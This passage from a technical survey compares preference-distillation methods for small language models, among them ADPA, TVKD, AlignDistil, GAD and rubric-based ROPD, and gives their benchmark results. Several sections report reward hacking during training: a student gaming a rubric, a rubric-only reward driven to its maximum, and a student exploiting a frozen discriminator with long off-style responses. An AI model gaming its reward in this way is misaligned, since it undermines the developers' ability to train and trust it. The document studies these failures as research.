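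This advantage differs slightly from the usual one because V includes the expected KL penalty. The DPO teacher's average score at a prefix is therefore β times its KL from the reference (0.057β in the example) instead of zero. This offset is the same for every token at that prefix, so it does not change how the tokens rank.

### What the reading assumes

The derivation assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, with each response's reward equal to the sum of its token rewards. It also assumes that the DPO teacher is the best policy for those rewards. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes DPO as equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback only under certain conditions, so the second assumption may not hold.

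Limited data are a more practical problem. The DPO loss depends only on each response's total log-ratio. If a winning response has a total of 10, the loss is the same whether one token contributes all of it or 200 tokens contribute 0.05 each. Preferences over every possible response would determine how the total is divided among tokens, but with a few thousand pairs the division depends on how the network generalises.

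Even a correct advantage does not show at which token a reward is given. If starting with A always leads to a reward of 1 and starting with B always leads to 0, the log-ratios are the same whether the reward is given at the first token or at the end. This ambiguity is harmless for training because the best policy is the same in both cases. Q(v) raises a more serious concern for distillation because it assumes the best possible continuation. A token that starts a good argument for an 8-billion-parameter teacher may be a poor choice for a student that cannot finish the argument.

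Direct evidence that DPO assigns credit to the right tokens is limited. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, then changed the salary to 250k and the job to a management position. The log-ratios changed at the altered words and stayed about the same elsewhere. This is encouraging, but it is one of a handful of examples, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues call the evidence qualitative.

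*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows another pair of responses in which DPO's token rewards were imprecise. *Se-DPO* (2026) found limited overlap between the 20% of tokens with the largest rewards at earlier checkpoints and the top 20% at the end of training. Token scores may therefore depend on when the developer stops training the teacher.

### DCKD and ADPA

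*Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduced two ways to learn from a teacher trained with DPO, because DPO itself had a weak effect on small models. DPO raised the MT-Bench score of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model by 0.34 points, but it raised a 1.8-billion-parameter model's score by only 0.07 and lowered a 500-million-parameter model's score by 0.02.

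Their simpler method, dual-constrained knowledge distillation (DCKD), matches the DPO teacher's next-token distributions on both responses in each preference pair:

Loss = fine-tuning loss on y⁺ + α · (forward KL along y⁺ + forward KL along y⁻)

When the student trains on the losing response y⁻, it learns what the DPO teacher would write after each prefix of y⁻, including prefixes that contain a mistake. It does not learn to copy the tokens of y⁻ itself.

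DCKD uses only the DPO teacher's probabilities. Advantage-guided distillation for preference alignment (ADPA) uses the change that preference training made to them:

1. Fine-tune the teacher and the student on 10,000 instructions with good responses. This produces the reference teacher and the starting student.
2. Train a copy of the reference teacher on preference pairs with DPO.
3. Have the starting student write a response to each prompt in the preference data.
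4. Run both teachers over these responses and store their log-ratios for about 50 tokens at each position.
5. Train the student with the loss below.

Loss = fine-tuning loss on y⁺ − γ · Σₜ Σ q(v) · ln(DPO teacher's probability of v / reference teacher's probability of v)

The inner sum runs over the vocabulary at position t of the student's response, q(v) is the student's probability for token v, and γ absorbs β. Because the sum covers the whole vocabulary, the student also learns about tokens it did not generate. The starting student generates the responses once, before the training in step 5, so they are off-policy after the first update, although Gao and colleagues describe them as on-policy data.

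If the student in the example above has probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), its average log-ratio is −0.17. A gradient step changes each logit in proportion to the token's probability times the gap between its log-ratio and this average. These products are −0.006, +0.058 and −0.052, so the step raises the second token's logit, lowers the third's and barely changes the first's.

The advantage term is an average weighted by the student's probabilities, so it is highest when the student gives all its probability to the token with the largest log-ratio. Only the fine-tuning loss counteracts the push towards that extreme. On the 1.8-billion-parameter student, a reward model's scores rose with γ up to 3 and then fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to over-optimisation.

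Rare tokens can make this worse. If DPO raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001, its log-ratio is 2.3, far above the second token's 0.41, although the DPO teacher would almost never generate it. The storage rule limits such extremes. When a token is in the DPO teacher's top 50 but not the reference teacher's, the software uses the lowest probability in the reference teacher's top 50 as the token's reference probability, which understates the log-ratio.

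The software omits tokens that appear only in the reference teacher's top 50. Preference training may have taught the teacher to avoid some of these tokens, but the student gets no direct penalty for them. Storing only 50 tokens therefore saves memory but introduces a slight bias.

A developer also needs the probabilities from both teachers, and the basic method requires a student with the same vocabulary. *CTPD* (2026) addresses preference distillation between models with different tokenizers, where token-level scores do not transfer directly.

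### Results with a small Llama student

In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues distilled Llama-3.1-8B into Llama-3.2-1B using two preference datasets, DPO-MIX-7K and HelpSteer2. For ADPA+ in the table, they first trained the student with DCKD, then used that student to generate the responses, and finally applied ADPA. The AlpacaEval win rates are against the ADPA student, which therefore scores 50%.

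| Training | DPO-MIX-7K: MT-Bench | DPO-MIX-7K: AlpacaEval | HelpSteer2: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before preference training | 3.29 | 25.1% | 3.29 |
| DPO | 3.40 | 33.2% | 3.38 |
| Token-level distillation | 3.40 | 34.1% | 3.58 |
| SeqKD | 3.74 | 29.7% | 3.44 |
| DCKD | 3.50 | 37.5% | 3.44 |
| ADPA | 3.88 | 50.0% | 3.62 |
| ADPA+ | 4.02 | 53.8% | 3.99 |
| Teacher | 6.26 | 81.7% | 6.38 |

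ADPA+ did best among the students on all three measures, but it closed only about a quarter of the gap to the teacher on MT-Bench with DPO-MIX-7K, and ADPA closed about a fifth. The student's accuracy on GSM8K arithmetic problems fell from 6.8% to 5.3% with ADPA and to 5.2% with ADPA+.

ADPA alone gave less consistent results for the three other students. With DPO-MIX-7K, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 student scored 4.53 on MT-Bench after ADPA, compared with 4.72 after token-level distillation and 4.96 after DCKD. Yet GPT-4 judged the ADPA student's AlpacaEval answers better than those of the students trained with the other two methods. The AlpacaEval win rates were not corrected for length, so longer answers may explain part of the disagreement between the benchmarks. ADPA+ had the highest MT-Bench score for all four students on both datasets.

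Gao and colleagues also tested each method with parts removed. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the AlpacaEval win rate against the complete version of the same method, and the second is the MT-Bench score.

| Version | 500M student | 1.8B student | 7B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCKD | 50.0% / 2.67 | 50.0% / 4.09 | 50.0% / 4.96 |
| DCKD without dispreferred responses | 40.3% / 2.60 | 39.9% / 4.04 | 37.9% / 4.68 |
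| DCKD with a teacher that had no DPO | 48.2% / 2.46 | 35.6% / 3.63 | 39.1% / 4.60 |
| ADPA | 50.0% / 2.56 | 50.0% / 4.12 | 50.0% / 4.53 |
| ADPA without the reference teacher | 31.6% / 2.43 | 36.6% / 3.78 | 46.2% / 4.45 |

Each removal reduced performance, though removing the reference teacher had a much smaller effect on the largest student. Without the reference teacher, the score becomes the DPO teacher's log-probability, which favours the first token in the three-token example instead of the second.

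This ablation does not show that ADPA beats ordinary on-policy distillation from the same DPO teacher, because the ablated version lacks the student's log-probability. In reverse KL, that term keeps the student from always choosing the token to which the teacher gives the highest probability.

Another test varied the text on which the teachers computed the log-ratios. Using the dataset's dispreferred responses had a win rate of 49.1% against using the student's own responses, compared with 30.6% for the dataset's preferred responses and 30.5% for the teacher's. Gao and colleagues argue that student text works best because it matches what the student will later have to continue. The result for dispreferred responses complicates this explanation, since the student did not write them. Flawed text may contain more positions where the student can learn something new from the advantage, especially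 as the fine-tuning loss already covers the preferred responses.

They also tried turning the advantages into a target distribution with a softmax, which gave a win rate of only 28.2% against ADPA. With their DPO teacher's β of 0.05, the target in the three-token example would be about (0.33, 0.34, 0.32), which loses nearly all the information in the advantages. Training towards the single token with the highest advantage did better, at 41.8%.

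### The granularity test

Gao and colleagues tested whether more detailed rewards help by comparing ADPA with two students trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in which the student writes new responses throughout training and a second network learns to predict future rewards. One student received the total log-ratio at the end of each response, and the other received each token's log-ratio as it wrote the token.

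| Training | When the reward arrives | Tokens scored at each position | AlpacaEval win rate against ADPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, sequence-level reward | End of response | None separately | 27.7% |
| PPO, token-level reward | Every token | The token the student wrote | 40.0% |
| ADPA | Every token | About 50 | 50.0% |

The comparison between the two PPO students is more informative because their rewards add up to the same total for any response, and both students had the same KL penalty and an added fine-tuning loss. The 12-point difference is therefore reasonable evidence that delivering the same total reward token by token makes PPO work better.

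Scoring more tokens may not explain all of the remaining 10 points, because ADPA and PPO also differ in other ways. ADPA trains on a fixed set of responses, while PPO keeps generating new ones, needs a reward-predicting network, and has more settings to tune. A fairer test would compare ADPA with a version trained on the same stored responses but using only the log-ratio of the token the student wrote.

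Gao and colleagues also give a theoretical argument about how many samples a learner needs to find the best next token. With a vocabulary of N tokens and k positions left, they conclude that the number is constant for ADPA, proportional to N for token-level rewards, and proportional to N^k for sequence-level rewards. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20 remaining positions, N^k is 10^100.

The constant for ADPA assumes that the token with the highest log-ratio is the best one. If so, the learner only has to look it up, because the search already happened during the teacher's preference training. If the log-ratio is wrong, the look-up returns the wrong token, and ADPA has no other signal about the rest of the response to correct the error.

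The other two counts describe exhaustive search, whereas PPO samples some responses and generalises from them, and the sequence-level student still won 27.7% of comparisons. Token-level scores also don't need N queries here, because one pass of each teacher gives the log-ratios of all N tokens at a prefix. The training methods therefore differ in how much of that output they use.

### TVKD: a value for each response

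In September 2025, Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed teacher value-based knowledge distillation (TVKD). It uses the DPO teacher's estimate of how promising a prefix is. Treating the teacher's logits z(v) as estimates of future reward, they define the value of a prefix as:

V = β · ln Σ exp(z(v)/β)

Each token's shaping reward is then the value after the token minus the value before it. TVKD adds these rewards to preference training on a fixed set of pairs, so the student does not have to generate any responses.

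Although TVKD defines a reward for every token, the rewards cancel when the loss adds them up. If a prefix has a value of 3 before a token, 5 after it and 4 after the next, the two rewards are +2 and −1, and their sum is just 4 − 3. The value of the prompt cancels between the two responses, which leaves:

Loss = −ln σ(student's margin − α · [V(end of y⁺) − V(end of y⁻)])

The teacher thus contributes one graded number per response. Suppose the student's margin is 1 and α is 0.7. DPO would update this pair with a weight of 0.27. If the winner's final value is 2 higher than the loser's, the weight rises to 0.60, and if it is 2 lower, the weight falls to 0.08. The same weight applies to every token in the pair. Kwon and colleagues show that the shaping rewards peak at words such as "sunlight" and "chlorophyll" in an explanation of photosynthesis, but the student's update does not use these differences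 between tokens.

Kwon and colleagues cite a classic result from reinforcement learning to argue that shaping leaves DPO's best policy unchanged. That result does not apply to TVKD when different endings have different values. In text generation, the final state contains the whole response, so a bonus for the final state is a bonus for particular responses. If every ending had the same value, the best policy would stay the same, but the teacher would contribute nothing and TVKD would be ordinary DPO.

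Another problem is that DPO doesn't determine the level of the value V, because it trains only the teacher's probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit at a prefix raises V by 5 but leaves those probabilities unchanged.

The experiments used the same Llama models and datasets as Gao and colleagues' main test, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and only the first turn of MT-Bench. Kwon and colleagues reran the competing methods:

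| Training | DPO-MIX-7K: MT-Bench | DPO-MIX-7K: win rate against ADPA | HelpSteer2: MT-Bench | HelpSteer2: win rate against ADPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3.70 | 47.0% | 3.77 | 44.5% |
| DCKD | 3.55 | 36.8% | 3.51 | 50.0% |
| GKD on one set of student responses | 3.52 | 36.6% | 3.41 | 40.8% |
| ADPA | 3.73 | 50.0% | 3.57 | 50.0% |
| TVKD | 3.97 | 52.2% | 3.98 | 54.9% |

TVKD did best throughout, though its 52.2% win rate is within sampling error of an even result. ADPA's advantage over DPO was much smaller than in the original experiments. On DPO-MIX-7K, DPO won 47.0% of comparisons with ADPA, up from 33.2% in Gao and colleagues' test, and on HelpSteer2, DPO scored higher than ADPA on MT-Bench. The change of judge and differences in how well each team tuned the baselines may explain some of this. Kwon and colleagues did not include ADPA+, the strongest version of ADPA.

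A TVKD ablation suggests that small differences in MT-Bench scores may be unreliable. Replacing V with the teacher's average logit lowered the score from 3.97 to 3.45, yet the resulting student still won 49.4% of AlpacaEval comparisons with the TVKD student. TVKD's MT-Bench lead over ADPA on DPO-MIX-7K is smaller, at only 0.24 points.

Kwon and colleagues also checked how often the shaping rewards identify the preferred response, and found that they did so 25.8% of the time, compared with 19.6% for log-probability. Random guessing between two responses would be right 50% of the time, so unless the figures measure something else, both signals usually favoured the wrong response. Kwon and colleagues nonetheless present the result as support for using the value as a soft label.

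These experiments do not compare sequence-level and token-level guidance under equal conditions, because TVKD and ADPA use different text, different losses and different quantities from the teacher. TVKD's results do show that a student can do well without separate feedback on each token.

### AlignDistil: a DPO reward as a target distribution

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlignDistil*, turned the log-ratio into a distribution for the student to match. They began with the usual objective of maximising a reward minus a KL penalty, and used the DPO model's log-ratio as the reward. If β₀ is the coefficient from DPO training, β is the strength of the new penalty and k = β₀/β, the target at each prefix is:

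target(v) ∝ ref(v) · (DPO model's probability of v / ref(v))^k

With k = 1, the target is the DPO model itself. With k = 2, the target in the three-token example is about (0.37, 0.60, 0.02), which goes further in the direction that preference training took. Unlike ADPA's advantage term, this objective has an optimum that still gives the other tokens some probability.

Zhang and colleagues present token-level distillation towards this target as equivalent to the original whole-response objective. This holds exactly for k = 1, but generally not for other values. Suppose the reference model picks A or B with equal probability at both positions of a two-token response. The DPO model does the same, except that after an initial A it picks A again 90% of the time. With k = 2, the best policy for whole responses starts with A 62% of the time, because an initial A makes a high reward possible, but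 the token-level target for the first position is still 50%. They differ because token-level training leaves out the continuation factor that Di and colleagues found with several teachers.

The final method makes two changes. It replaces the reference model in the reward with a "reverse" DPO model, trained on the same pairs with the winners and losers swapped. It also moves the target further beyond the DPO model at positions where the two models disagree more. On 1,000 test pairs, the DPO reward picked the preferred response 69.5% of the time, the reverse-model version 71.3% and a separate reward model 71.2%. Differences this small could be noise. But the DPO reward chose wrongly in about three in ten pairs even when judging whole responses, and this test doesn't measure how well it assigns credit to individual tokens.

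The experiments used two Qwen students with 1.5 billion parameters each. The DPO models had the same size and starting point as the students, so the results concern the form of the signal rather than the transfer of ability from a larger teacher. Qwen2.5-72B judged the answers.

| Training | Qwen2: AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Qwen2: Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5: AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Qwen2.5: Arena-Hard |
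|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 3.10 | 1.8 | 12.57 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 6.42 | 3.0 | 14.35 | 17.1 |
| DPO with β = 0.01 | 10.72 | 7.0 | 14.09 | 16.2 |
| PPO with a reward model | 4.86 | 2.7 | 18.06 | 15.9 |
| PPO with token-level DPO rewards | 8.92 | 6.7 | 16.54 | 18.2 |
| AlignDistil on dataset responses | 11.79 | 10.5 | 21.16 | 24.1 |
| AlignDistil on the student's responses | 12.93 | 11.0 | 19.45 | 24.0 |

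AlignDistil had the highest scores in every column. Part of its lead over DPO for the Qwen2 student comes from moving further from the starting model, since lowering DPO's β, which lets the student move further, closes most of the gap on AlpacaEval. This does not explain its lead for Qwen2.5, where lowering β did not help. Training on the student's own responses was better for one student and about equal or slightly worse for the other. The two PPO rows differ in both the source and the timing of the reward, and neither was consistently ahead.

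How far the target extrapolates beyond the DPO model affects response length as well as quality. For Qwen2.5, raising a fixed extrapolation weight from 1.0 to 2.0 increased the length-controlled win rate from 18.4% to 25.2% but nearly doubled the average response length. The adaptive weight reached 21.2% with responses only 4% longer than at the lowest fixed weight.

Zhang and colleagues compared reward granularities under much more equal conditions than Gao and colleagues did. They trained on 10,000 prompts with the same reward, the same KL coefficient and responses from the current student. They gave the reward for the whole response, for each sampled token, or for the full distribution at each position. The average reward per token rose most slowly with whole-response rewards. It rose more than twice as fast with full distributions as with sampled tokens.

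This supports the view that more frequent and more detailed signals both speed up training. However, Zhang and colleagues compared the students on the DPO reward they were trained to maximise, and did not report benchmark scores for the three versions. The experiment therefore shows how efficiently each signal optimises that reward, not whether people would prefer the resulting answers.

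## Scoring whole responses when the teacher gives only text

ADPA, TVKD and AlignDistil rely on token probabilities, which the companies behind the strongest models usually withhold. A developer who has only the teacher's text can use SeqKD or build fixed preference pairs, but neither method updates its training text as the student changes. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which studies small models that operate websites, adds that a teacher's text mixes its decisions with its style, so the student has to learn both.

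A black-box teacher can still guide the student on the student's own responses if each response gets a score based on the teacher's text. The score can come from a discriminator that recognises the teacher's writing, a mark the teacher gives, or a list of criteria that the teacher writes and checks each response against.

### How GRPO turns scores into updates

These methods usually train the student with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 with its DeepSeekMath model. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so it does without PPO's reward-predicting network, which according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is typically as large as the model in training. The student writes a group of responses, often eight, and response i with score rᵢ gets the advantage:

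Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation

If four responses score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.22, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training raises the probability of every token in the first two responses and lowers it for every token in the other two. A clipping rule stops rewarding changes to a token's probability beyond a limit, often 20%, in the intended direction. A small KL penalty keeps the student near its starting point.

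If all the scores in a group are equal, the student learns nothing from that prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives a group with scores of 0.70 and 0.71 the same advantages as one with 0.2 and 0.9. When responses are about equally good, the update may therefore mostly reflect noise in the scores.

Response length can also distort training. The usual loss divides each response's update by its length, so a long bad response gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. *OR Else* (2026) notes that a later variant, Dr. GRPO, corrects this bias, which can favour longer responses.

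### A discriminator as the scorer

Generative adversarial distillation (GAD), from Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, never asks the teacher to judge anything. The researchers collected GPT-5-Chat's responses to about 200,000 chat prompts. They then trained a discriminator, which starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that outputs one number, D(y), for a whole response. Its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss, with the teacher's response always the winner:

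Loss = −ln σ(D(teacher's response) − D(student's response))

The discriminator D provides the student's GRPO reward, and both models update at every step. As the student's writing gets closer to the teacher's, the discriminator has to find subtler differences.

The student and discriminator first need a one-epoch warm-up, in which the student trains on the teacher's text and the discriminator learns to tell the teacher's text from the student's. Without the discriminator's warm-up, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0 on the main test, no better than SeqKD's 49.2 and below the full method's 50.8. Using a discriminator larger than the student didn't help.

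In the main test, GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each of 500 prompts and rated the student's answer and its own from 1 to 10. The score is the student's percentage of the combined ratings, so 50 means equal ratings. The numbers in brackets are average response lengths in tokens.

| Qwen2.5 student | Before distillation | SeqKD | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.8 (339) | 47.5 (318) | 48.9 (438) |
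| 7B | 48.7 (345) | 49.2 (320) | 50.8 (414) |
| 14B | 50.0 (322) | 50.6 (319) | 52.1 (439) |

The teacher scored 51.7, with responses averaging 329 tokens. The gaps between scores look small because the scale is compressed. If the reference is rated 8, a score of 50.6 corresponds to a rating of 8.2, and 52.1 to 8.7. GAD also did better than SeqKD on three other instruction sets, where SeqKD sometimes left the student worse than before training.

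These scores are not corrected for length, and on the main test the GAD students' responses were a quarter to a third longer than their teacher's. Chi and colleagues also used GPT-4o scores to choose checkpoints, within a length limit. This makes their human evaluation important. In almost every comparison, people preferred GAD more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time.

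Updating the discriminator during the student's training was essential. A student trained against a frozen discriminator learned within about 300 steps to get high scores with responses of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's.

### What the discriminator's score measures

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, worked out what an ideal discriminator would output. Suppose there are only two possible responses. The teacher writes A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the student does the reverse. The discriminator then compares a teacher's A with a student's B in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs, and a teacher's B with a student's A in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The loss is lowest when the score gap between A and B equals the log of these odds, ln(64/4) = 2.77. In general, the ideal score is:

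D(y) = ln p(y) − ln q(y) + a constant for the prompt

Apart from the constant, this is MiniLLM's reward, so an ideal discriminator would provide the training signal for whole-response reverse KL without access to any probabilities. This fits a toy experiment by Chi and colleagues, in which GAD was mode-seeking and SeqKD was mode-covering. In principle, GAD could also have the future agreement bias and favour stock responses such as refusals, although a real discriminator only approximates the log-ratio.

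Training can also be unstable because the ideal score in this formula depends on q, which changes with every update. Suppose the student drifts from inventing facts to refusing questions. Its latest responses then contain few invented facts, and the discriminator can lose its ability to penalise invented facts. The student may then start inventing them again.

To counter this, Ma and colleagues kept a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons and drew half of each discriminator batch from it. They still updated the student only on fresh responses. If the pool in the example contains A and B equally often, the student text in each batch is 35% A and 65% B, and the ideal score gap falls from 2.77 to 2.01. With only two kinds of response, GRPO's standardisation would cancel this change. The pool affects the student only when it changes the order of the scores or their relative spacing.

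The researchers trained two students on GPT-5-Chat's responses and had three open models judge them. The table gives average scores over four instruction sets, again with 50 as parity:

| Student, judge | Before | SeqKD | GAD | GAD with pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
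| Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The pool added 1.0 to 2.0 points on average and helped in all 24 combinations of student, judge and instruction set. Those combinations share prompts and students, so they are much weaker evidence than 24 independent tests. The table also provides a second check on GAD itself, which beat SeqKD by 0.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the student and the judge.

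Over 748 updates in one run, the pool reduced the number of times the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance from six to one. The theoretical case for the pool is weaker. Ma and colleagues prove that old comparisons make the reward more accurate if they reduce its variance by more than the squared bias they add, but they assume this condition holds rather than measuring it.

### A mark from the teacher

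A discriminator the size of the student is unlikely to detect errors that the student cannot. The teacher can detect them, so another approach is to have it score the student's responses. In on-policy verbal distillation (*OVD*; Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the teacher scores each response, or each reasoning step, from 0 to 9.

The main argument for scoring whole responses is that scores take up far less memory than the teacher's full next-token distributions, though sampled-token distillation also avoids most of that memory use.

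OVD uses the mark only to filter the student's responses, replacing those below a threshold with text from the teacher. GRPO then trains the student on the mixture with a separate reward, which in mathematics is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The method therefore needs problems with known answers, and it is fully on-policy only once all the student's responses pass. Xiong and colleagues report gains of up to 25.7% on mathematics benchmarks after training on a single problem. Because the student is also rewarded for correct answers, this result does not show how much it can learn from the marks alone.

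### Rubrics

A mark indicates how good a response is but not what it lacks. Rubric-based on-policy distillation (ROPD), from Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, has the teacher judge specific qualities separately:

1. The teacher writes four answers to a problem, and the student writes eight.
2. The teacher reads all twelve and writes one rubric of 4 to 12 criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5.
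3. The teacher checks every student response against every criterion and answers yes or no. It does not see its own answers at this stage.
4. Each response's reward is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight, and GRPO updates the student.

Under the instructions, each criterion should be one that most of the teacher's answers meet and most of the student's do not. A criterion that all eight student responses pass, or all fail, would not help rank them. Criteria also cannot require the teacher's method or final answer, because a different approach may be valid and the teacher may be wrong.

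In one of Hong and colleagues' examples, the problem is to find when n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 is divisible by 2024. The first three terms equal n(n+1)(n+2), a product of three consecutive whole numbers, which is always even. Adding 1 makes the expression odd, so 2024 never divides it. The reasoning in Response A is sensible but lacks the general argument about odd and even numbers. Response B contains an invented derivation and a guess of 337.

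| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an explicit final answer | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Identifies the odd–even obstruction | 5 | No | No |
| Factorises the expression correctly | 4 | Yes | No |
| Argues coherently from step to step | 5 | Yes | No |
| Contains no invented or guessed numbers | 3 | Yes | No |
| **Weight earned** | **22** | **17** | **5** |

The rewards are 17/22 = 0.77 and 5/22 = 0.23. When the judge instead gave each response a single overall score, the scores were 0.70 and 0.55. The gap between the responses is 0.54 with the rubric and 0.15 without it.

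A wider gap makes noise less likely to reverse the order of the two responses. If each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the single scores would put A and B in the wrong order about 14% of the time, and the rubric scores almost never. Rubric errors come in larger steps, though, since one wrong verdict on a criterion with a weight of 5 changes the score by 0.23. A wider gap also doesn't necessarily produce a stronger update. If A and B were the whole group, GRPO would give them advantages of +1 and −1 with either set of scores.

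The example also shows how a student might exploit a rubric. Response B earns 5 points for stating a wrong answer, and response A earns 77% of the marks without the key insight. Hong and colleagues found that under 2% of responses scored highly without being substantively correct, and most of these occurred early in training. They attribute the low rate to a heavily weighted criterion for a correct final answer, but their instructions require only an answer to the right question in the right form.

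*PAPO* (2026) found a much worse case in mathematics. When the only reward was a judge's rubric score, reward hacking drove the score to its maximum of 1.0, while a reward that also depended on an answer check stayed moderate. ROPD may be less vulnerable because the teacher writes new rubrics from the student's latest responses, much as GAD continually updates its discriminator.

### Rubrics against token probabilities

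Hong and colleagues compared ROPD with token-level distillation, using Qwen3-30B-A3B as an open teacher and Qwen3-4B as the student. All methods used the same set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. The token-level baseline is sampled-token distillation, and ExOPD is a variant that amplifies the token-level reward to push the student beyond the teacher. HMMT is a competition for secondary-school students. The scores are averages over 16 attempts at each problem, with the models' extended reasoning mode turned off.

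| Training | Teacher gives | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT, February 2025 | HMMT, November 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | – | 24.2 | 20.8 | 10.4 | 7.1 | 15.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SeqKD) | Text | 26.7 | 22.5 | 11.6 | 8.3 | 17.3 |
| Token-level distillation | Probabilities | 47.9 | 38.8 | 20.4 | 24.2 | 32.8 |
| ExOPD | Probabilities | 50.7 | 41.3 | 22.4 | 26.7 | 35.3 |
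| ROPD | Text | 63.3 | 55.9 | 25.4 | 38.8 | 45.9 |
| Teacher | – | 76.3 | 61.3 | 33.3 | 55.0 | 56.5 |

ROPD closed 74% of the gap between student and teacher, while token-level distillation closed 42%. ROPD matched the token-level student's best AIME 2024 score after 1,600 training problems and 5.5 hours of elapsed time, compared with 15,400 problems and 34.4 hours for token-level distillation.

However, the teacher does more work per problem in ROPD. It writes four full answers, a rubric and a set of verdicts in addition to processing the student's responses, which is all it does in token-level distillation. The figures above imply about 12 seconds per problem for ROPD and 8 for token-level distillation. ROPD still finished far sooner, but elapsed time does not measure total computation. Hong and colleagues estimate the API cost of a full ROPD run at about $1,500.

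The extra work also gives the teacher more information. A token-level teacher evaluates each token using only the tokens before it. The ROPD teacher solves the problem four times and then reads complete responses. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using a teacher as well as two kinds of signal.

In tests outside mathematics, *OPD Before RL* (2026) narrowed this difference by giving the token-level teacher the rubric. The student improved on all three benchmarks but still scored below one trained by reinforcement learning directly on rubric scores. *OmniOPD* (2026) also reports that text from the teacher can work better than its probabilities. Its teacher checks chunks of several tokens using only text, and its student's mathematics scores were up to 28.6% higher, in relative terms, than those of a student trained with standard token-level distillation.

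Hong and colleagues' comparison leaves the size of ROPD's lead uncertain. It omits full-vocabulary and top-K matching, which avoid some of the problems of the sampled-token version. It also omits ordinary reinforcement learning with a program that checks the final answers, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires a teacher.

### Does the teacher's probability track correctness?

Hong and colleagues explain the result by how well each signal separates correct from incorrect responses. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. Their main figures are 0.90 for rubric scores and 0.35 for the teacher's average log-probability per token, which would mean the teacher tends to give incorrect responses a higher average than correct ones.

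The figure of 0.35 applies only to responses from students that had trained with ROPD. The results for other students are less dramatic:

| Who wrote the responses | AUC, rubric | AUC, teacher's log-probability | Wrong direction, rubric | Wrong direction, teacher's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 0.86 | 0.66 | 25% | 47% |
| Token-level students | 0.88 | 0.52 | 20% | 50% |
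| ROPD students | 0.90 | 0.35 | 15% | 60% |

The last two columns show how often a signal would give a response an advantage with the wrong sign, given whether the response is correct. They are more relevant to GRPO because they compare responses to the same problem. The teacher's log-probability gets the sign right only about half the time, even for the untrained student, while the rubric gets it right about three-quarters of the time.

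But token-level distillation uses each token's log-ratio as the reward instead of this average. A wrong answer can have a high average probability and still get a heavy penalty at the token where the mistake starts, as in Lu's ice-cube example. The table is good evidence that rubric scores track correctness, but only indirect evidence of why the token-level student did worse.

### Rubrics against simpler scores

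In practice, a developer with a black-box teacher chooses among ways of scoring text. Hong and colleagues compared four of them, using GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher and the same Qwen3-4B student each time. Their version of OVD uses the teacher's score directly as the reward, so it is nearly the same as the plain judge in the table.

| Source of the score | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT, November 2025 | AIME 2024, with extended reasoning |
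|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 24.2 | 20.8 | 7.1 | 70.4 |
| Discriminator (GAD) | 27.5 | 23.3 | 14.1 | 70.7 |
| Mark from 0 to 9 (OVD) | 61.6 | 55.7 | 37.9 | 71.7 |
| Judge's overall score | 62.5 | 56.6 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
| Rubric (ROPD) | 65.0 | 58.8 | 41.7 | 75.4 |
| Teacher | 80.8 | 67.1 | 57.5 | 80.8 |

Asking the teacher for only an overall score gave 94% of ROPD's gain on AIME 2024. The rubric's lead of two to three points is probably real, since it is consistent across the mathematics tests, but most of the benefit came from having a strong model judge the student's responses.

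GAD's poor result fits this explanation, since its teacher never receives the student's responses as input. Hong and colleagues suggest that the discriminator could distinguish the student's mathematics from the teacher's so easily that its scores barely differed between student responses. GAD's successes were in chat, where sounding like the teacher is closer to the goal than it is in mathematics.

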